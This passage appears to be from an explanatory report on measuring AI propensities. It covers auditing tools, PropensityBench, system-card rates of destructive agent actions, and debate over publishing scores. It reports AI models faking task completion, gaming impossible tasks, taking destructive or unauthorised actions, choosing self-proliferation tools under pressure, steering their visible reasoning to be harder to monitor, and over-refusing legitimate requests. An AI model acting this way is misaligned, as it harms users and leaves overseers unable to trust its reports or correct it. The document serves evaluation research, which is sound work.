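Changing how much the auditor reasoned gave a W of 0.38 over four settings, which means the average correlation was only about 0.17. Changing the length of the conversation gave a W of 0.63, or an average correlation of about 0.51. Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias in nearly every configuration, so that result is fairly reliable, but the order of the other three models isn't.

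Gupta and colleagues warn that Bloom is poorly suited to checking whether code works or whether an agent has really completed a task. This is the most serious gap, and it concerns the fault Greenblatt complains about most. An invented terminal makes it worse, because no tests actually run and the auditor writes the results. Greenblatt also found that models reviewing an agent's work sometimes accepted a misleading write-up, and that they missed cheating far more often when he didn't tell them what kind to look for.

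An evaluator can still use Petri and Bloom to look for flattery, deception in conversation or a willingness to exceed instructions. A real repository with a hidden test is better for catching false claims of completion. The engineer could ask the agent for six date formats, then run her own examples of all six and compare the results with the agent's closing message, without needing a judge model.

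### Offering a model dangerous tools

Some harmful habits are hard to test because the model can't yet do the harmful thing. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives models simulated tools that stand in for dangerous abilities. A model that couldn't carry out a cyber attack unaided can still choose a tool described as doing so, and the choice is some evidence of what the model might do if it had the ability.

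The benchmark has 5,874 scenarios and 6,648 tools in four areas: cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself). The scenarios put the model under pressures such as scarce resources or the prospect of more autonomy. Sehwag and colleagues report that both open and proprietary models frequently chose the high-risk tools under pressure.

The design largely separates demands from incentives. The tools remove most of the difficulty, so the results mainly show how the model's choice changes with the incentive. The design also guards against a false sense of safety, since a model that behaves well only because it lacks an ability may behave differently once it gains that ability. But calling a simulated tool is easy in an artificial setting, and a model that suspects a test may not treat the danger as real. The benchmark therefore gives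 better evidence that pressure weakens a model's restraint than of how often the model would cause harm in real use.

### What developers report about their own models

Developers run many such tests themselves and publish the results in system cards, which describe a model's risks and safeguards. One of Anthropic's tests measures how often a coding agent takes destructive actions in a production system. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Opus 4.5 failed in 25.0% of cases, Opus 4.6 in 8.2% and Mythos Preview in 0.8%. If the test resembles real work, an agent with Mythos Preview's failure rate would still do damage in about eight of every thousand such situations.

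Anthropic also reports that its models have become more honest about results. It says Claude Opus 4.8 is much less likely than any earlier model to leave flawed code unreported, and takes far fewer reckless or destructive actions than Opus 4.7. Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes acts recklessly or destructively. The model's card places it roughly level with Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview, so a newer and more capable model isn't always better behaved.

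OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated browsing and office work. Sify reports that the company says Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or take more access than it needs. OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor, because the model can sometimes control what appears in its visible reasoning. This makes the first result a little less reassuring, since evaluators often rely on that reasoning to tell a mistake from a deliberate breach.

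Greenblatt's experience is a reason not to take such cards at face value. He had read favourable descriptions of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, then found both models much worse in his own work. He attributes the difference partly to his unusual tasks, partly to Anthropic fitting its models to its own measures, and possibly to commercial pressure to understate problems. He also points out that Mythos Preview still gamed impossible tasks about 20% of the time when clearly told not to, a rate similar to that of earlier models. This is consistent with the drop to 0.8%, because deleting production data and faking a solution are different faults, which is why one summary claim about how well a model behaves can't replace separate rates for each.

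### Checks before release

For Astra, OpenAI introduced what it calls a blocking alignment evaluation, a test of conduct that a model has to pass before OpenAI's own staff can use it. OpenAI also says that preparing Astra for release required stronger protections against unauthorised actions and misuse in cyber attacks.

New safety and security requirements also affected training. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI restarted a large training run it had paused, but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

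A capability benchmark can't replace an alignment evaluation, because a model may well score higher by breaking into an extra system to finish its task. But OpenAI attributes the stricter controls to Astra's ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws, so the controls are only weak evidence that a behavioural result alone would stop a release.

### Whether outsiders should publish the scores

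Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of Transluce, argues that people outside the AI companies should put much more work into measuring behaviour. He says capabilities will rise anyway because every developer has a strong incentive to raise them, and better capability tests may even speed this up. He sees behaviour as easier to influence. If sycophancy scores are public, no developer will want its model to have the worst one, and its researchers will have a number to improve.

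Steinhardt also thinks that developers won't build all the necessary tests themselves. A test may reveal a conflict between a company's interests and its users', for instance if a model keeps people talking at the expense of their well-being. Other habits, such as a tendency to seek power, have little effect on short-term sales. He expects large alignment failures to grow out of many small habits that training has rewarded, which makes even mundane faults worth tracking. Transluce builds tools for this work, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

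There is reasonable evidence that developers respond to measures they have adopted themselves. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 and reports progress on many of the behaviours it tracks. It is less certain that a ranking by outsiders would have the same effect, which probably depends on whether customers look at it.

The main objection is that developers will train models to the test. If a company adjusts its training until a published score improves, the model may learn to behave well only in situations like those in the test. Greenblatt suspects that this is already happening with the companies' internal measures. He thinks companies can also fit a model to staff impressions, though less easily than to a score. Bloom's developers also warn that their scenarios could end up in future training data.

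An evaluator can measure the problem by keeping some situations private. Suppose a model makes false claims of completion in 30% of runs on both a public and a private set. A year later, its successor does so in 5% of runs on the public set and 22% on the private one. The public rate fell by 25 points and the private rate by 8, so about a third of the apparent improvement carried over. The two sets should be equally difficult, and the evaluator has to replace private situations that leak. A tool such as Bloom makes this easier because it can write new situations from the same description.

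The public has to trust whoever holds a private test. Anthropic gave trust as a reason for passing Petri to Meridian Labs, since people are more likely to accept results from an organisation that doesn't sell models. But Petri's default seeds are public, so anyone can still train on them, even with a neutral owner.

Pressure to improve one score can also push a model into the opposite failure. On some cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. A ranking based only on harmful compliance would show just the improvement. Anyone who publishes such a score should also publish a score for the opposite failure. Otherwise, an agent could look honest by adding invented doubts to every fix it reports.

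Despite these problems, publishing seems better than not publishing. If only the developer measures a habit, buyers have to rely on its figures, which are at least as open to the same objection.

### Propensities in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lists a model's propensities alongside its capabilities as possible sources of systemic risk, and evaluations under the Code can cover both. The European Commission published the Code in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The propensities listed in its safety and security chapter include misalignment with human intent, a tendency to deceive, unreliable performance, and harmful resistance to changes in the model's goals.

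The chapter applies only to the most advanced models and to very large-scale risks, such as loss of control or major cyber attacks. Overreach by an agent with access to many systems could fall under it. Telling an engineer that two unsupported date formats work would hardly count as a systemic risk, so the Code gives a developer little reason to publish how often its agent does this.
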